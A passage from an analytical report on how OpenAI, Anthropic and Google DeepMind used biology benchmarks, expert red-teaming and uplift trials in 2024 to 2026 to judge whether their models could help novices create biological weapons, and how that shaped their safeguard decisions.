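That conclusion holds. ProtocolQA meets only the first condition, Cloning Scenarios meets only the second, and nobody outside OpenAI could judge whether the tacit knowledge test met either. o1-preview may still have been no real help to novices. OpenAI's study with GPT-4 had suggested that laboratory access and expertise were larger obstacles than information. If so, the claim about hands-on skills could be true whatever the exam scores. But then the exams weren't evidence for it, and OpenAI was relying on a general belief about laboratory work that its unfinished study was supposed to test.

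OpenAI and Righetti disagreed partly about the burden of proof. OpenAI released o1-preview because it had not found that the model gave help at the High level, while Righetti wanted evidence that it did not. OpenAI was cautious in one respect, since it rated the models just as risky with their safety training as without it. It could have applied the same caution when deciding between Medium and High.

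### ProtocolQA without the answer options

OpenAI changed its tests within three months. Its *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December, covers the full version of o1 and drops Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI also rewrote the 108 ProtocolQA questions without answer options, so the model had to explain in its own words how to fix the protocol. OpenAI called the new version harder and more realistic, which seems right, because a beginner whose experiment fails has no list of five possible explanations to choose from.

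OpenAI also collected its own human baseline by giving the free-text test to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score, presumably for the answers they agreed on as a group, was 57%. All the models scored below both figures.

Without the answer options, o1-preview's score fell far more than the experts' did. OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1 performed similarly on the free-text questions, eight points above GPT-4o. The next card, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), gives o3-mini 23% and describes that as similar to both, so o1-preview fell from 81% with options to somewhere around 23% without them. The experts' score fell from about 79% to 42%, which means o1-preview went from level with experts to roughly half the median expert's score. Some of the model's fall could come from a change in scoring,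 if OpenAI no longer took the most common of many answers as the model's answer.

This answers half of Righetti's objection, because the models now clearly fail. The other half becomes harder to answer, because the more difficult a test is, the less certain it is that a model must pass it before it can help a novice. Making a test more difficult is also an easy way to get a model to fail.

In the free-text version, the protocols are common and OpenAI describes the planted errors as "egregious", so a tutor who misses three out of four of them doesn't seem very useful. But the median scientist in OpenAI's baseline scored only 42% and presumably gets experiments to work anyway, so that score is evidently not the minimum needed to be useful in a laboratory.

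A person can also ask more than once. If a model finds the right fix 23% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts would be right about 65% of the time (1 − 0.77⁴). Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a beginner would still have to work out which suggestion was right, perhaps by running the experiment again. The beginner's chance of finding the right fix is therefore lower than 65%, but it may be well above 23%.

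The most useful test would compare novices working alone with novices using the model. If novices scored 5% alone and 25% with the model, that would be a large improvement, even though both scores would be far below the experts'. OpenAI's baseline of 19 scientists can't show this improvement because it compares the model with experts, while the High risk level depends on how much the model can help novices.

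OpenAI described all its results as lower bounds on what a model could do. It uses research versions of its models, which won't refuse, to find the worst case. But on free-text ProtocolQA, the research version of o3-mini scored 18%, five percentage points below the released version.

### Expert scores for the tacit knowledge test

In the December card, OpenAI added the human scores that the tacit knowledge test had lacked, a median expert score of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. Every model it tested scored above the median but not above the consensus. In the o3-mini card, published on 31 January 2025, OpenAI replaced the median with a stricter threshold of 63%, the 80th percentile score among experts with doctorates.

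So Righetti's suspicion about the test was correct. OpenAI had used the test to support its claim that o1-preview couldn't help novices. If the questions had not changed, both scores it reported for o1-preview in September, 69.1% and 66.7%, were higher than those of about four out of five experts, as was GPT-4o's 66.7%.

How worrying this is depends on which human score you compare the models with. The experts' consensus score of 80% shows that as a group they still knew more than any of the models. But a novice who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to have a panel of experts to consult, so an individual expert seems the more relevant comparison. However, the ProtocolQA results are a reason not to read too much into that comparison. Models that could match experts at choosing a fix from a list did far worse when they had to come up with one, and the tacit knowledge test was still multiple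 choice.

In the o1 system card, OpenAI added 50 free-text questions about tacit knowledge, based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had run into during their careers. The o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points on these questions, a clearer difference than the multiple-choice version had shown in September. OpenAI treated the result as background information, partly because it graded the answers against an ideal response.

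The December card also included BioLP-bench, a free-text test of finding errors in protocols, which Righetti had recommended for a second opinion. o1-preview scored 36%, close to the published expert average of 38.4%, whereas on a similar test it had scored about half as well as the median scientist. The choice of experts may explain part of the discrepancy, because BioLP-bench used graduate students for its baseline. The gap between two other models also differed across tests. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA with answer options, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. Nobody has a good explanation for this. When two tests of the same skill show such different gaps between models, a developer should hesitate to base a safety claim on either test alone.

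| Card | ProtocolQA | Human scores on ProtocolQA | Human scores on the tacit knowledge test | OpenAI's position on novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Multiple-choice | None given | None given | Models "cannot replace" laboratory skills |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | Free text | Median 42%, consensus 57% | Median 57%, consensus 80% | Unchanged |
| o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | Free text | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Models "cannot yet replace" laboratory skills |
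| Deep research, 25 February 2025 | Free text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Models "on the cusp" of meaningful help |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | Free text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Still "on the cusp" |

The consensus score on ProtocolQA fell from 57% in the December card to 54% in the January card, although both figures apparently came from the same 19 scientists. OpenAI did not explain the change, but no conclusion depended on it.

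### From "cannot replace" to "on the cusp"

The word "yet" in the o3-mini card was the first sign that OpenAI expected its position to change. OpenAI changed it less than four weeks later in the *Deep Research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025. Deep research was a version of OpenAI's forthcoming o3 model that browsed the web and wrote long reports. OpenAI left out the sentence about hands-on skills and wrote instead that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future, but kept the rating at Medium.

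By then deep research had been public for about three weeks. OpenAI had launched it on 2 February, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI launches “Deep Research,” an agent to automate complex online research tasks* (2025). *We’re in Deep Research*, a commentary, argues that launching it without a system card went strongly against the spirit of commitments developers had made at the White House and in Seoul. The public learned that OpenAI's models were close to the High threshold only after one of them was in use.

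The new language is hard to explain by deep research's scores, which were only slightly higher than earlier models' and passed no human baseline that those models had not already passed. On free-text ProtocolQA, deep research scored 28%, up from o3-mini's 23% but well below the scientists' median of 42%. On the tacit knowledge test it scored 72% with web browsing and 68% without, and the research version of o3-mini had already scored 68%. Its best result on SecureBio's virology questions was 62%, three points above o1. On WMDP's biology questions it scored 90%, up from 86% for o1 and o3-mini.

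The long written questions about biological threats may have mattered more. The research version of deep research, without browsing, scored above 20% on the questions for every stage of creating a threat, including ideation, where the o1 models had done poorly. But OpenAI described that test as close to saturation, as it had for o3-mini. OpenAI did not say which tests it meant by "several". Perhaps it was extrapolating from the trend, or had reconsidered what its existing results meant. Since deep research ran on an early version of o3, OpenAI may also have had a good idea of what its next models could do.

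A model that can browse the web may find the answers to a published test. OpenAI considered WMDP and BioLP-bench contaminated for this reason and saw some risk of contamination for ProtocolQA, although browsing made little difference to any of the three scores. The tacit knowledge test and the virology questions were unpublished, so a gain from browsing on those meant that the model had found and applied helpful information. Such a gain should count towards the biological weapons risk, since an attacker can let the model browse too.

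OpenAI also asked outside experts for their judgment. Based on the test results and limited time with the model, they concluded that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This judgment is more relevant to the definition of High than any exam score, but the standard is lenient. A novice could get meaningfully improved help without being fully enabled, and a better-than-average novice could get further.

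Free-text ProtocolQA was the only test with a human baseline on which deep research scored clearly below individual experts, so if any published score kept its rating below High, it was that one. Deep research scored above the average human on the virology questions, above the published expert average on BioLP-bench and above the 80th percentile of experts on the tacit knowledge test.

That gap had narrowed by April. On 16 April OpenAI (2025) published a card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, the first under its revised framework. It concluded that neither model reached High, and repeated word for word that its models were on the cusp. On free-text ProtocolQA, every version it tested scored below the scientists' consensus of 54%, but one beat their median of 42%. That version was a "helpful-only" o3 (trained by OpenAI not to refuse requests) that could browse the web.

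A helpful-only model with a browser reasonably approximates what an attacker would have after bypassing o3's safeguards. It did better than the typical scientist at explaining what had gone wrong in an experiment, on a test that OpenAI had made harder and more realistic four months earlier. OpenAI warned that the model might have found hints in online discussion of the public questions, and a single result slightly above a baseline from 19 people is weak evidence. The score had still crossed the one individual-expert baseline that earlier models had missed, and OpenAI did not change its rating.

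Outsiders could infer from this that the scientists' median was not OpenAI's threshold for High, but they could not tell whether the consensus was the threshold, or whether any score on this test would have been enough for a High rating. OpenAI had explained in the o1-preview card that it used "indicators", test results that map to possible risk levels, and that its Safety Advisory Group looked more closely when a model approached one. But it did not publish the indicator values for biology. In July 2025 it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, and published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the day of the launch.

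### Why o1 and o3 both scored 59%

OpenAI had shown with ProtocolQA how much a question's format matters, but it still tested virology with multiple-choice questions, using a single-select version of SecureBio's 350 questions. In December, o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o, and in April o3 also scored 59%. Every model in the April card, including GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.

Those figures showed no progress on practical virology by OpenAI's models in four months, but o3 did better than o1 when SecureBio later tested both on its multiple-response version, which requires the full set of right options. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti noted in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They suggested that the easier format might have become saturated, so that a better model could no longer get a better score.

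A stricter format could reveal a difference. Suppose again that each question has five options and that a model judges each one independently, with the same accuracy. The model then needs about 81% accuracy on each option to score 35%, and about 85% to score 44%. A four-point improvement on individual options becomes a nine-point improvement in the final score. On a single-select question, a model only has to recognise the best option, so it can be quite wrong about the others without losing a mark.

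The two sets of results came from slightly different questions as well as different formats. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI used an early variant of SecureBio's test. Chance could also have hidden some of o3's improvement. On 350 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so two models with the same score may differ somewhat in ability. Separating these effects would require a comparison on identical questions. Until someone makes one, the nine-point difference is better evidence that o3 had improved than that the format alone had hidden the improvement.

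OpenAI could have warned readers of the o3 card that picking one option was the easier way to take the test, as it did for ProtocolQA. It could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use multiple-response questions, because SecureBio published it after the card. The missing warning matters because OpenAI was telling the public at the time that its models were about to cross the High threshold, while the virology score in the card showed no movement towards it. OpenAI's 2026 system card *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* lists a multi-select virology test next to the free-text version of ProtocolQA.

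## May to August 2025: Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards because they cannot rule out the risk

OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024 because it had not found that the model gave help at the High level. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent two months later.

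Anthropic planned to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had final results for the model on any test. It had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, but the card for that model reported better performance in every domain and some uplift in trials where people worked on stand-ins for weapons tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also warned that its next models might soon be near or past the ASL-3 threshold. After the February launch, it decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted to have the protections ready before its policy might require them and to start improving them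 early.

By 2025 Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic described applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution that the policy allowed, but the policy's wording left it little choice, since it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

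A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Without a fixed date, a model could look harmless merely because rival chatbots had become just as helpful.

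Anthropic used separate AI models to monitor conversations with Claude Opus 4 and block a narrow range of content related to biological weapons. It paid outsiders who found reliable ways to bypass these filters, and it used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate questions and to add moderately to its computing costs. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

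### How Claude Opus 4 did on its tests

Anthropic designed most of its tests to help rule out the risk. It tested many intermediate versions of each model, including some without safety training, and gave all the scores to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. The published results come mostly from the final models, so the two decision-makers may have seen higher scores than those published.

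| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 questions on biological weapons, marked by hand | Expert level on more than 80% (27 questions) | 17 | 17 |
| VCT, multiple-response | Experts' 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four multiple-choice parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Nearing human level |
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
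| Long-form virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Trial of people planning to acquire a weapon | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

The 33 questions were private and open-ended. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote them, and outside experts marked the answers against a rubric for each question. Anthropic compared the results with those of novices, people with degrees in the field and people with doctorates, all of whom had answered in the summer of 2024. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 questions, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had marked the answers.

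The threshold was also a strange one for ruling out help to beginners. A model that knew exactly as much as a typical expert would do better than the experts on about half of the 33 questions. Matching the experts also counted towards the threshold, so the model would score somewhat higher, but it could still fall well short of 27. A model with an expert's knowledge of biological weapons could therefore count as safely below the level at which it helps someone with a science degree.

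VCT had the opposite problem, because its threshold was too low to distinguish between the models. Anthropic used the multiple-response version and set the threshold at the virologists' average of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that, and Claude Sonnet 4 did too, with a slightly lower score. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. That could be the highest achievable score only if more than half of the questions were faulty, which is implausible given how carefully SecureBio reviewed them.

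They are right that the test still had plenty of room to separate better models from worse ones. But the threshold was no longer useful, because every new model could be expected to pass it. Anthropic could have set a higher one, but nobody had an argument for why, say, 45% was dangerous when 30% was not.

Anthropic's threshold on LAB-Bench was human-level performance on all four parts it used. Claude Opus 4 reached or exceeded that level on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and a part about DNA sequences, but fell well below it on FigQA, which tests interpretation of scientific figures. FigQA alone kept the model below the threshold, though it seems the least relevant of the four parts to coaching a novice, who can look at a figure without the model's help.

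Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August for the updated Claude Opus 4.1, reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 68% on ProtocolQA and 55% on Cloning Scenarios. FutureHouse's experts scored about 79% and 60%. If Anthropic used those experts' scores for comparison, the August figures do not support its statement in May that Claude Opus 4 had reached human level on both parts. Different prompting may explain the discrepancy, since in May Anthropic had shown the model worked examples before each question.

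The long-form virology tasks tested whether a model with software tools could complete a complicated process from start to finish. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences. Each task required the model to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols. A score between 50% and 80% meant the model needed more testing.

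Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one of the two tasks, which exceeds Anthropic's published threshold of 80% for rule-in evidence for ASL-3. It is the only result in the table that exceeds a threshold meant to show danger. Anthropic said only that the scores increased its level of concern. It did not say whether a model had to exceed 80% on both tasks.

The 83% is the best of five attempts, so it may overstate the model's ability. For another biology test in the same card, Anthropic preferred the average over many attempts to the best one, because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That reasoning could also apply here, at least to any part of the task that a beginner could not check.

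For the red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days trying to get the models, including versions without safety training, to help with weapons. They judged whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Claude Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

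### The acquisition-planning trial and the 125% puzzle

Anthropic also ran a human uplift trial, which tests how much an AI model helps people with a task. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, compared seven AI companies in July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 63%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so no plan would have worked as written.

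Anthropic divided each group's average score by the internet group's. The result was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an earlier round that Deloitte re-marked with the new rubric. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 may be too low because its group used an early version that was probably less capable than the released one.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that the upper threshold makes little sense with the scores Anthropic reported. With a baseline of 25%, a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125%. If the highest possible mark is 100%, the ratio could not go above 4 with any model. The threshold could be reached if marks can go above 100%, but the card does not give the range.

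Anthropic gave an alternative threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift", which it did not define. If that means the simple difference between the two groups' scores, the group with the model would need to score 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided the difference by the score of the group with the model. It probably did, because a ratio of 5 then gives exactly (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. The two thresholds would therefore be equivalent, and both impossible to reach. By this formula, Claude Opus 4's raw uplift was 0.60.

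Perhaps Anthropic chose the ratio before the trial and expected the internet group to do worse. A ratio of 5 is achievable if that group scores 20% or less. But a weakness of any ratio is that the same plans written with Claude can look safe or dangerous depending on how well a handful of other people do without it. With an internet average of 25%, the limit for acceptable risk is 70%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Had the internet group averaged 22%, the ratio would have been 2.86, which is over the limit. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either way on the internet group's average, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance.

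Anthropic was therefore sensible not to treat 2.53 as a pass. It wrote that the result was close enough to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3. That was stricter than its published threshold, and probably the right reading of a small trial. It also meant that Anthropic made the decision by judging how close was too close, not by applying the threshold.

Anthropic called written plans a much weaker proxy for real attempts, which also depend on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. It did not know how uplift in a trial translated into real-world uplift, and estimated this with a probabilistic model.

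### The results Anthropic cited

Anthropic explained the decision by saying that Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some stand-ins for weapons tasks. It said the model did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, showed more concerning behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers, and used tools better in multi-step work. Several outside testers had also told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic did not list a multiple-choice score among its reasons.

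Claude Sonnet 4 provides a check on this account, because Anthropic gave it the same tests and released it under ASL-2. On the question sets, the two models were on the same side of every threshold. Both beat the experts on VCT, neither reached human level on all of LAB-Bench, and both scored 17 out of 33 on the private questions. If Anthropic had considered only those thresholds, it would have had no reason to treat the models differently. The models differed on the long-form tasks, in the trial, and in the red-teamers' judgment.

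Claude Opus 4 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on VCT and on most of LAB-Bench. But its lead on VCT was only slight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not needed ASL-3.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product combined deep research's ability to read many sources with a browser it could operate and a terminal for running code. OpenAI treated it as High capability for biological and chemical risk, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

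OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework in April. The 2023 version barred the release of any model whose risk remained High after safeguards. In the version OpenAI applied to ChatGPT agent, High describes a model's capabilities, and OpenAI can release a High model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. This allowed OpenAI to classify ChatGPT agent as High and launch it on the same day.

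It reported results on four sets of questions, all of which it had used before.

| Question set | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | None given | Above 20% for each of the five stages |
| 350 virology questions from SecureBio, multiple-choice | Average 40% | Every model above the average, including GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA, free text | Median 42%, consensus 54% | ChatGPT agent highest, every model below both |
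| Tacit knowledge test, multiple-choice | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Every model between the two |

The scores alone don't obviously explain the change. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions, even with a browser and without training to refuse requests, and it scored in the same range as they did on the tacit knowledge test. On the long written questions, o3 with a browser had also scored above 20% for every stage.

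The evidence from free-text ProtocolQA had weakened since April, when OpenAI reported a score of 43% for the helpful-only version of o3 with a browser. In July, OpenAI reported a lower score for that model after removing more results in which the model might have found the answers online. It had been the only model to beat the median scientist on this test, and its revised score no longer did, but OpenAI still raised its safeguards that month.

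Outside testers saw more of a difference. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tried a helpful-only version and found it roughly as good as o3 on tasks that did not benefit from gathering and analysing many sources, but better on tasks that did. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

Their clearest numerical result came from World-Class Biology, a set of very hard questions that SecureBio wrote with experienced biologists. The testers picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If ChatGPT agent had only o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Choosing questions that o3 usually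 failed also made the gap wider than it would be on questions picked at random.

The same team found that ChatGPT agent had no advantage over o3 on VCT. It answered the ten questions that o3 could already answer and failed the fifteen that o3 usually failed. It scored below o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun answering quickly without its usual searching. Those low scores therefore understated the model's ability.

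OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but it was weaker on tasks that required operating software or carrying out several steps, partly because of technical faults.

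The experts expected the model to help graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields most, who already had laboratory experience and judgment. They thought that an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and that wrong details from the model could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. This is mixed evidence for a rating about novices, since the experts expected the greatest benefit to go to people who were not novices.

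### Small steps from the cusp

OpenAI based its decision on the combined effect of recent improvements. It wrote that each might look minor by itself, but together they could move a model past the High threshold. Its earlier models were already very close to that threshold, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better.

The argument addresses a flaw in comparing each model only with the last one. If a company looks more closely only when a model gains at least five points on its predecessor, six releases that gain four points each will add 24 points without triggering a review. Anthropic had the same concern about a set of questions on unusual biological engineering, where it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as the reference point for Claude Opus 4. It called this a "frog-boiling" problem and declined to treat a similar score as strong evidence that the newer model was safe.

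But the accumulation argument does not explain why OpenAI gave a High rating in July and not in April. Its models had been on the cusp of one since February, and the improvement in o3 had not been enough in April, yet in July OpenAI treated another small improvement as enough. SecureBio's findings about searching or the seven experts' ratings may have made the difference. OpenAI may also have been waiting for its safeguards to be ready, because a High rating in April would have obliged it to have them in place for o3. It did not give that as a reason, whereas Anthropic said that it had prepared its safeguards before it knew whether it needed them.

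In August OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, again as a precaution and without claiming definitive evidence. Anthropic kept ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.1 the same month. It judged the update too small to require a new assessment, so it ran only automated tests and gave low priority to those already saturated. It still reported LAB-Bench scores, which were within two percentage points of Claude Opus 4's on every part, but it tested mainly to check that the model remained below ASL-4.

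### Whether a different multiple-choice score would have mattered

A higher score could hardly have changed either decision, because it would have supported adding safeguards, and both companies were already adding them. For example, if ChatGPT agent had beaten the experts' consensus score of 80% on the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for the same rating.

If Claude Opus 4 had scored 15% on VCT, below the virologists' average, Anthropic would probably still not have ruled out the risk, given the results on the long-form tasks and what the red-teamers had told the company. By Anthropic's own account of rule-out tests, a score that low should have allowed the company to rule out ASL-3. But the model did miss the targets on LAB-Bench and on the 33 private questions, and in the trial it stayed within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, and Anthropic still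 did not rule out the risk.

A very low score would also have looked like a testing error, because earlier, less capable models from both companies had already passed the human baselines in virology. Testers would first have suspected that the model was refusing to answer or that they had prompted it badly. SecureBio had just seen something similar with ChatGPT agent's quick answers.

The scores may have had more influence before 2025. OpenAI's argument started from the claim that its models were already on the cusp, and if the multiple-choice tests were among the unnamed tests behind that claim, they helped support it. From that starting point, a small improvement was enough to justify safeguards. Each baseline that Anthropic's models passed removed one reason to think they could not help a novice, and most of those reasons were gone by the time of the decisions.

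Anthropic also used the scores to persuade others. In September it published *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), in which a chart of Claude's scores passing those of the virologists on VCT supports the claim that models can outdo specialists in their own fields. Anthropic then turns to the acquisition-planning trial because, it says, a model's performance on a "quiz" is not enough to judge how much the model contributes to the risk.

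### Epoch AI's verdict

In June 2025, before ChatGPT agent was released, Ho and Berg judged that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its safeguards, because the results of these limited tests made the risk plausible and gave no grounds for dismissing it. They praised Anthropic for giving thresholds and for reporting ten kinds of biological test for Claude Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, although the lack of detail meant that readers had to take much of the reporting on trust. They also noted that Anthropic's decision process was rather opaque.

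Weak evidence can justify a precaution if the precaution's burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Adding safeguards is then worthwhile when the harm they would be expected to prevent if the model is dangerous is more than ten times the burden they impose. Safeguards block some legitimate biology questions and moderately increase computing costs, but that burden is small compared with even a slight reduction in the chance of a pandemic.

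The same reasoning would not justify every precaution. If the only available safeguard were to withhold the model altogether, the developer would lose far more by using it, and it would matter much more whether the chance was 10% or 1%. Saturated multiple-choice tests could not have distinguished between the two. Ho and Berg thought that reducing the uncertainty might require harder tests, and that answering the most sceptical critics would probably require trials in which people did physical laboratory work.

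## 2025 and 2026: how Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta use the same tests

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done with their own models. It took this precaution because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with a weapon. That month xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, published biology scores for Grok 4.

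Google DeepMind and xAI both used WMDP and SecureBio's virology questions. Google DeepMind showed the scores in a chart but relied mainly on expert judgment. xAI measured Grok 4's biological capabilities with these tests and cited those capabilities as its reason for filtering requests about biological weapons.

### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind tests its models against the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model at one of these levels could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help someone with few resources follow scientific protocols, making that person much more able to cause mass casualties. Ho and Berg consider this level similar to ASL-3 and to OpenAI's High level.

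Google DeepMind also sets an internal alert threshold well below each critical level. In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it says that if a model stays below the alert threshold, its models are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests. That depends on testing often enough. Ho and Berg note that under an earlier framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The updated framework seems to have no such numbers. Google DeepMind also did not publish threshold scores for its biology tests, so outsiders could not check how large the safety margin was or how fast new models were reducing it.

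Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this violated the company's public commitments. The technical report followed in June. Google DeepMind had tested the model on SecureBio's virology questions in single-select form, three parts of LAB-Bench (ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and SeqQA, which is about DNA sequences) and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on all of them. Outside researchers later redrew the chart of these scores with expert baselines.

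Google DeepMind shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and reported the average score. Shuffling cancels out any habit of picking a particular position, such as the second option, and averaging avoids the boost that a majority vote can give. But more runs can't make up for having few questions. With 33 cloning questions, the number OpenAI used, 100 runs produce 3,300 answers. Treating every answer as independent evidence would give a score of 50% a margin of error of under two points, while treating the 33 questions as the sample gives a margin of about 17 points, though comparing two models on the same questions would narrow it. Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains statistically significant, but the strength of that evidence depends on which calculation it used.

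Google DeepMind used the questions because it considered a model that can't answer them less likely to be able to cause severe harm. It described the knowledge they test as necessary for helping an attacker, but not sufficient. On that reasoning, only a poor score is informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than any earlier Gemini model, so its scores did not support Google DeepMind's conclusion that the model was below the critical level.

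The support came from experts who read the model's answers to open-ended questions, each about one step of a longer process. They found the answers detailed and accurate, and in some areas potentially usable, but the model did not consistently or completely get a user past the main bottlenecks. Google DeepMind added that users could already get much of this content from Gemini 2.0. This offers limited reassurance because the critical level compares the model with using no generative AI, not with the previous Gemini.

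Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. For weapons, the company predicted that no model developed before the next regular tests was likely to reach the critical level.

### Deep Think reaches the threshold and Gemini 3 Pro does not

Within weeks, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think cast doubt on that prediction. The model explores several hypotheses in parallel, and Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model reached the alert threshold for weapons, and the company needed further study to find out whether it had also reached the critical level.

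Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done the same without reaching the threshold, so this result can't explain why Deep Think reached it, unless the size of the gain mattered. Google DeepMind gave the model's general capabilities and a red-teaming exercise as its two main reasons. In the exercise, eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside worked through specific scenarios covering everything an attacker with few resources would need to do. They estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they judged that the model provided substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

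Estimates from fifteen people are soft evidence. They are at least estimates of the right thing, which an exam score is not.

The exam scores may have helped earlier, when Google DeepMind chose the scenarios partly because of early signals from its recurring tests, which include the multiple-choice questions. Using an inexpensive exam to decide where experts are needed would be sensible, but Google DeepMind does not specify which results prompted which scenarios.

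Google DeepMind launched Deep Think with measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and a process for disabling abusive accounts. By November it had decided that the model had not reached the critical level after all, so the June prediction had held. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, especially on Cloning Scenarios. The two models' VCT scores did not differ significantly.

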